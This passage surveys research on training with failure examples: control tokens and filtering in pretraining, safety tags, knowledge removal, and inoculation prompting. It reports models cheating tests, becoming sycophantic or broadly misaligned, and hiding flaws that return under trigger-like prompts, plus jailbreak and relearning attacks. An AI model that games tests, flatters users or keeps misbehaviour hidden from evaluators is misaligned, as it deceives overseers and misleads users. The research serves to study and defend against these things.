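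*Self-NPO* (2025) needs no preference labels. It fine-tunes a copy of the generator on the generator's own partly finished images, which makes the copy worse, and uses that copy for the negative prediction. The table compares Self-NPO with Diffusion-NPO on SDXL.

| Negative prediction | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL itself | 22.06 | 28.04 | 0.625 | 6.114 |
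| Diffusion-NPO | 22.25 | 28.98 | 0.683 | 6.136 |
| Self-NPO | 22.26 | 28.24 | 0.670 | 6.226 |

Self-NPO did about as well on PickScore and better on the aesthetic score, but it gained much less on HPSv2.1. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) had already used a copy trained on synthetic images in this way. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) reduces the compute needed by training only a small adapter in the middle of the network, then steers away from the cruder prediction it produces.

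Steering a generator away from a weaker copy of itself improves its images, even though nobody tells it which ones are bad. This could work even if limited capacity caused the errors, since a weaker copy would presumably make the same errors more often. Better images after negative guidance therefore don't show that the generator had only lacked a label for its failures.

### Written negative prompts in 2026

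Developers still use negative prompts, written by hand or by machine, which don't require images of failures. *SIDiffAgent* (2026) uses a language model to write them for Qwen-Image, a newer generator, and its example for portraits includes "multiple heads" and "extra limbs". Image generators still produce defects, and *DIAMOND* (2026) proposes reducing them during generation without training.

Reddy, Harini and Chandana (2026), in *Advanced Image Generation*, fine-tuned a language model on pairs of main and negative prompts so that it could write a negative prompt from a main prompt. They also trained a classifier to reject bad intermediate images, but it performed worse than chance. They support the negative prompts only with example pictures of a deer in a misty forest. The language model's list for the deer includes "poorly drawn hands" and "malformed hands", so it seems to have learned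 what negative prompts usually contain rather than what was likely to go wrong in this picture.

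## Good and bad tokens in pretraining: label the failures or remove them?

Wu and colleagues needed generated images to find enough failures to label. The web text used to pretrain language models already contains plenty of insults, leaked personal details and badly formatted code. Developers can remove this material, or keep it and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by training models from scratch.

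### Labelling every sentence

A program splits the training documents into sentences, or into lines for code, and scores each one. A classifier estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic. For personal information, a detector counts items such as names and email addresses. For code, a style checker counts violations of PEP8, the official style guide for Python. A sentence or line that scores at or below a threshold gets a "good" token in front of it, and any other gets a "bad" token.

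A sentence was labelled bad if it contained even one piece of personal information or had a toxicity probability above about 0.06%. Many "bad" sentences were therefore probably harmless, but both labels had plenty of examples. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents.

The model trains with the ordinary loss on both the text and the tokens, so it also learns to predict the tokens. When generating text, it might write a good sentence, produce a bad token and then continue with something toxic. To prevent this, the program starts each output with the good token and sets the probability of the bad token to zero. In the tests on toxicity and personal information, the program blocked both tokens after the start, so only the first sentence had a label.

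### Other uses for the same scores

Filtering drops every document whose average score falls below a threshold, deliberately making the failure rare or absent in the training data. The model then repeats the remaining documents several times, so that it trains on as much text as models trained with the other methods.

Korbak and colleagues also tested three methods that keep the bad text but need no label. One of them, unlikelihood training, lowered the probability of every word in a bad sentence, including harmless words like "the".

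Reward-weighted regression instead multiplies each sentence's loss by exp(R/β), where the reward R is the negative of the toxicity probability and β controls how strongly R affects the weight. With β = 1, the value used in the experiments, a perfectly clean sentence has a weight of 1 and a certainly toxic one has a weight of 0.37, so the model still learns to imitate the toxic sentence, but more slowly. Advantage-weighted regression is similar, but bases the weight on the sentence's reward minus the reward estimated by a second prediction layer.

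Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens of either mixed text or Python code. The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training data. Labels reduced average toxicity by 92%, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat labelling on code style. The two weighting methods helped only slightly.

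Filtering appeared to reduce general ability more than labelling did. As a rough measure of ability, Korbak and colleagues checked how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Filtering did worst of all the methods on this measure for personal information and code, while labelling offered one of the best trade-offs on every task. The table shows another measure, the average score on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark after fine-tuning on each.

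| Pretraining method | Models trained to avoid toxicity | Models trained to avoid personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Good and bad tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Most of these averages varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points between fine-tuning runs, so the table shows no clear difference between labelling and filtering. In a test of writing working programs, filtering did at least as well as labelling, and only filtering matched ordinary training when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. The evidence that filtering damages ability more than labelling does is therefore mixed.

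### Prompts designed to cause failures

The researchers also had InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, write prompts meant to elicit each failure. Over ten rounds, it was given the most successful earlier prompts as examples and wrote new ones. Labelling and filtering were generally the most robust, though unlikelihood training was by far the most robust for toxicity and the least robust for personal information. Models trained with every method were still getting worse after ten rounds.

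The worst prompt found for the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the labelled model's worst prompt and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model's. But the labelled model's worst prompt for personal information produced 0.058 detected items per character, more than the ordinary model's 0.036. The labelled model's prompt was a list of invented email addresses, which the model presumably continued. Even a well-trained good token may have little influence when the preceding text makes a bad continuation so likely.

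### Labelling throughout or only at the end

Developers usually pretrain on unlabelled text and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues tested this approach by introducing the tokens only after models had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining. The final score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with tokens throughout, 0.0018 with tokens for the second half, and 0.0023 with tokens for the last tenth. Under adversarial prompting, the model trained with tokens throughout took ten rounds to leak as much as a fine-tuned model did after one.

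They conclude that never learning a bad behaviour is better than learning it and then unlearning it. But the models also differed in how many labelled examples they saw, so the benefit could come from seeing more of them as well as from seeing them earlier. Adding control tokens to an already trained model also made it noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, nearly a third of the shorter run. Even that run was long by normal standards, since fine-tuning often uses less than 2% of the training budget.

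Labelling only some of the data may be enough, though. Korbak and colleagues cite the PaLM 2 report, in which Google had good results reducing toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining text.

### Why the comparison says little about loops

The filtered model avoided toxicity well without being given labelled examples of it. Keeping the bad text may have helped simply because that text contains other useful things. The filter removed whole documents, including their good sentences, whereas the tokens marked individual sentences. Filtering out only the bad sentences would have tested more fairly whether failure examples themselves are valuable.

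Toxicity and repetition also have different causes. A model writes insults largely because it imitates text that contains them, so removing that text removes much of the cause. Human text contains hardly any severe repetition loops, so filtering them out would not fix the problem, and there would be little text to label with a bad token.

Some other failures survive filtering. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on no images flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Further training on only safe images raised this to 25.3%.

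### Adding toxic text on purpose

If toxic examples help a model to recognise toxicity, developers might want more of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added text from the forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data.

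They argue that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so features share directions in its internal activations. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank as more examples of it were added. If toxicity overlaps with other ideas in this way, suppressing it will damage them too. More toxic examples should give toxicity a more distinct direction.

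The researchers then used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it generates text. They found directions associated with toxicity in 30 attention heads and shifted the activations away from those directions. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. The last column gives the prediction loss on ordinary web text, and a lower loss is better.

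| Training data and control | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no control | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, no control | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The toxic data made the model more toxic without steering, but with weak steering it was much less toxic than the clean model steered the same way, at almost the same loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen but made the model's predictions considerably worse. The benefit peaked at about 10% toxic data.

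Other methods benefited unevenly from the toxic data. Direct preference optimisation reduced ToxiGen toxicity to 38.86 with the clean model and 27.45 with the 10% model. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions showed a much smaller difference, reaching 39.27 and 37.62. The strongly steered models were also tested with an attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with clean data and 38.5% with toxic data, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

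Li and colleagues also tested labels by writing "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post" before the training text, then asking the model for a non-toxic post. The model scored 18.99 on ToxiGen but 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, where it did hardly better than the clean model without any control. It isn't clear whether the labelled data included 4chan posts. If it was only C4, the model had very little toxic text from which to learn the difference between the labels, so the comparison would be unfair to labelling.

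Adding toxic text therefore seems to make some methods of control more effective, but also to make the model more toxic when they aren't used. That is a serious drawback for a model that anyone can download and run without those controls.

### Tags for harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a special tag to help detect harmful text as the model writes it. They scored web text for safety and inserted the tag only into the unsafe passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of each passage's length.

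Because the tag appears within harmful text, the model learns to predict it there. At every step, a modified beam search called SafeBeam checks how likely the model is to produce the tag after each possible continuation. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then keeps the most probable texts among the rest. SafeBeam thus uses the tag to detect harmful text as the model writes, whereas Korbak and colleagues give the model a label and ask for text to match. In this respect SafeBeam is closer to DIRECTOR, which trains a classifier alongside the language model.

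Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. This last step often weakens refusals even though the data is harmless. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
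| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues rewrote moderately unsafe passages to keep the information but explain the risks, and turned the most harmful passages into refusals and lessons about ethics. Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe, which they attribute to the model never having seen what it was supposed to refuse. Korbak and colleagues got good results from filtering, but the tests were different, and a model that rarely writes insults unprompted can still fail to recognise a harmful request.

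Adding the tag only during instruction training left a success rate of about 30%, compared with about 8% for tags in pretraining. But the 8% figure matches the full method, so that model probably also had the rewritten text and other additions, which would explain part of the difference. Developers also use labels only in fine-tuning for the narrower purpose of containing a flaw in the fine-tuning data.

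*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), varied when the tags and rewritten text first appeared. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, with only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100%. With SafeBeam, introducing the tags and rewritten text from the start generally gave the safest output. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when these were introduced after 20% or 60% of training, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Simple classifiers were most accurate at separating harmful from safe text when they used activations from models trained with tags from the start.

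The comparison shows that rewriting, refusals and tags together work better than removing harmful text. Models that started later saw fewer of these examples, but more examples did not always give better results. The comparison has no model trained on unaltered web text, so it doesn't show that removing harmful text is worse than leaving it alone.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes another way to keep the harmful context without teaching a model to continue it, and it uses no control token. The training text keeps its unsafe opening, but a stronger model rewrites what follows, so the model being trained is trained to continue unsafe text safely. When the method was used to continue training an existing model, safety improved by 18.5% relative to standard pretraining.

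### When removal works better

The strongest results in favour of filtering concern knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter used a keyword list and dropped 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of it, and were over ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

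A control token would not provide this protection. A model trained on labelled weapons research would still learn the research, and anyone with a copy of the model could ask for it with the bad token or fine-tune the model to ignore the tokens. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. They also tried adding false documents about the same topics, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on questions about the real subject.

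In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering made refusals easier to teach, whereas Maini and colleagues found that it made them harder to teach. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder instead of dropping whole documents. The largest model then predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

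They next trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model had an easy task, because it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it had not. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it uses familiar words in an unfamiliar context. In support of this, their filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A repetition loop is more like toxic text than medical text, since it can consist entirely of common words.

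Filtering can reduce bad behaviour as well as knowledge. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic significantly reduced bias in small models and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the effect on bias depended on which sentences were removed. Rewriting the toxic sentences to remove the toxicity reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

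Developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data before pretraining. But filters make mistakes, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an advertisement for cannabis sweets that passed every filter tested. Labelling relies on the same kinds of classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags a useful document, filtering deletes it, while labelling keeps it in the data with the wrong label. A harmful document that the classifier misses stays in the data either way, but labelling also marks it as good.

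### Using the removed text as a warning

Text that a filter removes can still serve as examples of failure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the medical text less probable. Like unlikelihood training, this method penalizes the failures directly, and it needs no control token.

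They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Models with about one billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million with the added penalty. The penalty also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, but had little effect on general text.

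Although a factor of 20 is large, an attacker could easily supply 2.09 million tokens, since that is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood far more fine-tuning, but their evaluation measured knowledge of specific facts. A model can probably learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them.

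## Inoculation prompting: labelling a flaw so that it stays behind the label

Models often learn a useful skill and a flaw from the same fine-tuning examples. For instance, programming answers may use correct Python syntax but cheat on the tests. Filtering out such examples would also remove the skill. Good and bad tokens like those Korbak and colleagues used require a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. With inoculation prompting, developers instead put a request for the flaw before every example, fine-tune as usual, and leave out the request when people use the model.

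A control token is useless if it never varies, but inoculation prompting can still work with a constant label because that label is a request in ordinary language, which the model could interpret before fine-tuning. The method therefore depends on the model already connecting the request with the flaw. Researchers have recently tried to create that connection where it was missing.

### Learning one habit out of two

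Two teams published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Every example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". After training, they gave the model ordinary chat requests without this instruction, and it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

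In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish half included the instruction, the model never answered in Spanish. This second result is less surprising, because only half the examples had the instruction, as in ordinary conditional training.

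Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the value the visible test expected. They tried four prompts that asked for code that would pass only that test. With two of them, the model solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think it learned syntax and instruction-following from the cheating solutions.

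Both teams were also concerned with more serious flaws. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing code with security holes, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this on three datasets with a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strongly worded prompts cut the rate of emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, a larger reduction than placebo prompts achieved.

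*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why asking for the flaw reduces it

Tan and colleagues suggest that asking for the flaw in the prompt makes it less surprising to the model. If a model gives a flawed answer a probability of 1% normally and 50% when the prompt asks for the flaw, the request lowers the loss on that answer from 6.6 bits to one bit. The flaw should therefore change the model much less during training. The request does not make the useful part of the answer more likely, so the model still has to learn it.

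Wichers and colleagues put this into a formula. Let d be how strongly the untrained model shows the flaw by default, e how strongly it shows the flaw when the prompt asks for it, and t how strongly the training data shows it. If the model ends up matching the data under the prompt, its behaviour there changes by t − e. A fraction k of that change carries over to normal use:

default after training = d + k(t − e)

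The table uses invented values on a scale from 0 to 100, with d = 10, t = 80 and k = 0.9.

| Flaw when the prompt asks for it (e) | Change under the prompt | Default after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the prompt has no effect) | +70 | 73 |
| 50 | +30 | 37 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 |
| 90 | −10 | 1 |

In the last row, the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training improves its behaviour. In a comment on the blog post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project says they now think the method works this way. The original theory was that asking the model to cheat would make cheating count as obedience.

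The formula predicts that prompts that elicit the flaw more strongly should protect better. Wichers and colleagues tested this on many prompts. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 for both cheating on tests and sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Small changes in wording could also matter in ways the formula doesn't explain. For example, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in one prompt against sycophancy made it much less effective.

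*Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out a practical difficulty with these results, to which Mallen contributed. Fine-tuning seems to need quite specific prompts, so developers have to know in advance how the model will misbehave. But general prompts have worked well in reinforcement learning in which the model trains on its own answers.

### When the model does not show the flaw on request

If the untrained model ignores the request, e equals d, and the formula predicts little protection unless k is small. Wichers and colleagues found an exception. None of their prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, which they attribute to its lack of training in following instructions, but the same prompts still reduced cheating after fine-tuning. Four unrelated instructions, such as one about Python style, worked much worse.

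One possible explanation is that a request can make a flaw far more probable but still too rare to notice. If the request raises the probability of a cheating answer from 0.01% to 1%, a small test may find no cheating, but the loss on that answer falls from 13.3 bits to 6.6. Another is that the request began to work partway through training, because the fine-tuning examples also taught the model to follow instructions. Wichers and colleagues did not test either explanation.

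Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, studied three flaws that they chose because prompts could not reliably elicit them.

| Flaw | Why the request fails | Wanted habit | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in a cipher | The model can't do it | French | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Hate speech | The model refuses | Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Sycophancy | The base model follows instructions unreliably | Capital letters | Gemma 2 27B |

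The cipher moves the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second eight places, and so on, so "le chat" becomes "sm jpjd". The inoculation prompt stated the rule, but the model couldn't apply it before fine-tuning, and the prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher. Prompts also failed to suppress hate speech and sycophancy. The Gemma result suggests that the protection Wichers and colleagues saw in Qwen 2 was not typical of base models.

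### Supplying the flaw with an adapter

Riché and colleagues instead train the flaw into the model temporarily. They use LoRA adapters, small, removable corrections to a network's weights that Wu and colleagues also used for Stable Diffusion. They train the first adapter on examples that show only the flaw, then freeze it and attach it to the model while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

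In the cipher experiment, the first adapter did some of the enciphering, so the second mainly had to learn French. After training, the model could write French without reliably using the cipher, although the mixed data contained no readable French. Adapters also suppressed hate speech, and they were the only method that even partly suppressed sycophancy in the base model.

The method thus uses failure examples to make up for a missing association. The cipher adapter needed about 48,000 of them, and the other two needed nearly 5,000 each. For hate speech, the researchers had an uncensored model write the examples. Failure examples did not have to resemble the mixed data closely. In six other experiments, adapters trained on a different collection of conversations worked about as well as ones trained on the same questions.

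The result depended on which adapter was attached. An adapter with random weights gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. One trained on an unrelated trait reduced the flaw somewhat, but also reduced the wanted habit.

Even ordinary fine-tuning taught the cipher poorly, so it is a less demanding test than it sounds. After 50,000 examples, the decoded French scored only a little above 0.20 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The basic adapter suppressed wanted habits more than prompts did. Versions that learned when to weaken the first adapter kept more of the wanted habit but suppressed the flaw less. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered the best trade-offs, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. In a separate test with models trained on reckless sports advice, Africa and Holmes found that the adapter erased the habit they wanted to keep.

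### Teaching the association first

Another option is to teach the model what a label means before using it for inoculation. Tan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob", in capitals when it said "You are Alice", and in normal English under a third prompt. This was ordinary conditional training with contrasting examples. They then fine-tuned the model on capitalised Spanish answers, using one of the names as the inoculation prompt.

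After the first stage, "You are Bob" affected the learning of Spanish about as strongly as an explicit request for Spanish, which it had not done before. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a request for capitals, and the researchers do not explain why. A learned association can evidently replace an existing one, but not reliably.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this on a much larger scale with a new token. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents that used the new token as the name of a "quarantine" mode. The documents described AI systems that behaved badly only in this mode, and explained that researchers used it to study unsafe behaviour. After teaching the model to chat, they fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, then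 tested it without the token.

| | Risky advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No special documents | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Documents about several kinds of unsafe behaviour | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The same system prompts did not reduce misbehaviour when used without the documents and without making the name a single token, so the prompts alone do not explain the reduction.

Three other controls make it less clear how much the token's meaning matters. Their documents described a mode in which the AI related everything to baking, talked about the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaved as usual. On average, these controls reduced risky advice by 9 percentage points and other misbehaviour by 13, while documents about unsafe behaviour reduced risky advice by 32 points and other misbehaviour by 20. About two-thirds of the reduction in other misbehaviour therefore appeared even when the token had nothing to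 do with behaving badly.

As the researchers increased the documents from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, the rate of risky advice fell to 0.26 at 300 million and then rose to 0.38. They suggest that with too many documents, the examples of bad behaviour may stand out more than the statement that the behaviour belongs only in the special mode. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model.

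Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the token against risky advice and about equally well against other misbehaviour. When reinforcement learning rewarded only harmful advice, the token with the broadest set of documents kept misbehaviour outside the special mode near the minimum in every run, whereas ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Ordinary prompting was again better when the researchers also rewarded following formatting instructions.

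### Flaws that return under similar prompts

Inoculated models have still trained on the flaw, and the flaw can return. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. The average rate of misaligned answers was 1.2% with an empty system prompt and 48.1% when they restored the training prompt.

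A user might never write that prompt, but other prompts can have a similar effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could misbehave under harmless prompts with the same form as the training prompt, and even under prompts with the opposite meaning. Standard tests missed this because their questions did not resemble the training examples. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when the models trained on their own answers or when the training examples included reasoning, both of which developers often use in reinforcement learning.

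The special-mode token had the same weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues left out the token but told the model it was in another mode with a related name, the rate of risky advice rose from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51. The same prompts had produced no risky advice before the fine-tuning on it, so the model must have linked the flaw to more than the token.

Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would bring a flaw back. They compared the model's hidden state (its internal activations just before it begins to answer) with the average state during inoculated training. They also compared the wording of the prompts, using a separate model that represents text by its meaning. The table shows how well each comparison ranked the prompts by how strongly they revived the flaw, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

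| Suppressed behaviour | Model | Hidden state | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Developers could use hidden states to find risky prompts whose text looks harmless. But the study covers only two behaviours and one family of models, and it doesn't show that the similarity in hidden states causes the flaw to return.

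Removing an adapter may be safer than removing a prompt, because users cannot directly recreate the adapter. In three of their experiments, Riché and colleagues searched for harmless prompts that revived a flaw. They found many after inoculation prompting, no new ones with the basic adapter, and some with the adapters that learned when to weaken themselves. An automated search with another AI model also found no significant increase with the basic adapter, though the researchers call this result weak evidence.

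### Wanted habits can stay behind the label too

The formula also applies to habits developers want the model to learn. If the request already elicits such a habit, training teaches less of it. Wichers and colleagues showed this with GPT-4.1 mini. Asking for short answers during training suppressed brevity and left playfulness almost intact. Asking for playful answers suppressed playfulness and also prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to sound warmer.

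A habit can also become tied to the training prompt even if the prompt is unrelated to it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this conditionalization and studies it in seven set-ups. It corresponds to a low k in the formula. With k = 0.3 and the other values as before, a prompt that elicits nothing would leave the flaw at 31 instead of 73, which would look like successful inoculation. But a wanted habit with the same starting point and the same level in the data would also reach only 31.

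A placebo prompt is therefore an important control. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions worked much less well than requests for the flaw, so conditionalization can't explain all of the benefit. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next makes the model less dependent on any one phrase. Riché and Warncke found that this can restore wanted habits but often brings back much of the flaw too.

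### Mixing in clean examples

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, propose leaving the inoculation prompt off a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted habit without the flaw. In their main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data. They repeated these examples to fill 25% of the training positions and paired them with varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and requests not to show the flaw. Every other example kept the inoculation prompt, which gave the model a contrast that is missing when all examples carry the same label.

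Across six combinations of model and habit, the method reduced the flaw and kept more of the wanted habit than ordinary inoculation prompting. Repeating the same clean examples without changing their prompts helped less, so the benefit came partly from the contrast between prompts. The repeated 5% of clean examples reduced the flaw about as much as 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition.

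The clean examples have to show the behaviour developers want. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues used neutral English answers as the clean examples in an experiment meant to teach French, the model hardly learned to answer in French. Mistaking flawed examples for clean ones also made the flaw much more common, while the reverse mistake did little harm. Developers should therefore leave doubtful examples under the inoculation prompt.

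Clean data without this pairing can hide a flaw without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good chat answers, without an inoculation prompt. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the trained GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the format of the code. Even training on 10,000 good answers after the insecure code did not remove the problem.

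Varied prompts lower this risk without eliminating it. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments, the models still showed the flaw when asked for it. Across all the prompts that didn't ask for it, they showed more of it than models trained only on clean data. Replacing some of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened the flaw roughly in proportion when it was directly requested, so with half replaced, it appeared about half as strongly.

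### A label that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes combine clean examples with a learned token that typed text can't produce. They add the token to a finished model and train only the token's two vectors, one for reading it and one for predicting it. The training material comes from about a thousand pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but only one has the flaw. The model has to pick, for example, which of two answers contains more of whatever the token names. They then fine-tune the model with the token in front of flawed examples and varied prompts in front of clean ones, and delete the token's vectors before release.

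The next table averages results across three models, each with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and two kinds of bad advice. All four versions used the same fine-tuning examples, half of them clean. The last column shows how often the models gave misaligned answers when someone typed the English request or a close variant.

| Label during fine-tuning | Danger of advice without the label (0 to 1) | Misaligned answers to the English request |
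|---|---|---|
| English request | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English request, with extra training on the pairs | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| New token with the vectors of an ordinary word | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token trained on the pairs | 0.129 | 1.8% |

Teaching the token its meaning reduced dangerous advice from 0.152 to 0.129, but the difference was clear in only three of the six cases. Even the token with an unrelated meaning came fairly close to matching the English request. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless label didn't work, but they put it before every example. Here half the examples were clean and didn't have the token, so fine-tuning itself could teach the model what the token marked.

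The trained meaning mattered more for stopping other prompts from triggering the flaw. The untrained token shared its vectors with an ordinary word, and on two of the three models, typing that word brought the flaw back almost as strongly as the token did. Typed text could also substitute for a token with random vectors. When the flaw was tied to the trained token, none of 21 typed prompts raised the danger score on sports and financial advice more than 0.02 above the original model's. Stronger attacks that required access to the weights partly succeeded on two of the models.

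The flaw remains in the model and reappears if the token's vectors are put back. Africa and Holmes suggest that a developer could use this to keep a dangerous skill available to trusted users. They also tested GRAFT, a method that confines the effects of flawed examples to separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. GRAFT usually suppressed the flaw more than the token did, but it could also remove useful behaviour. On sports advice with Gemma, 13% of GRAFT's answers gave the wanted historical background, compared with 89% for the token.

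The token worked poorly against harassment and sycophancy. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the token, and 17.7% with an English request and clean examples. Typed text couldn't produce the token in this experiment either, so the flaw appeared without any label.

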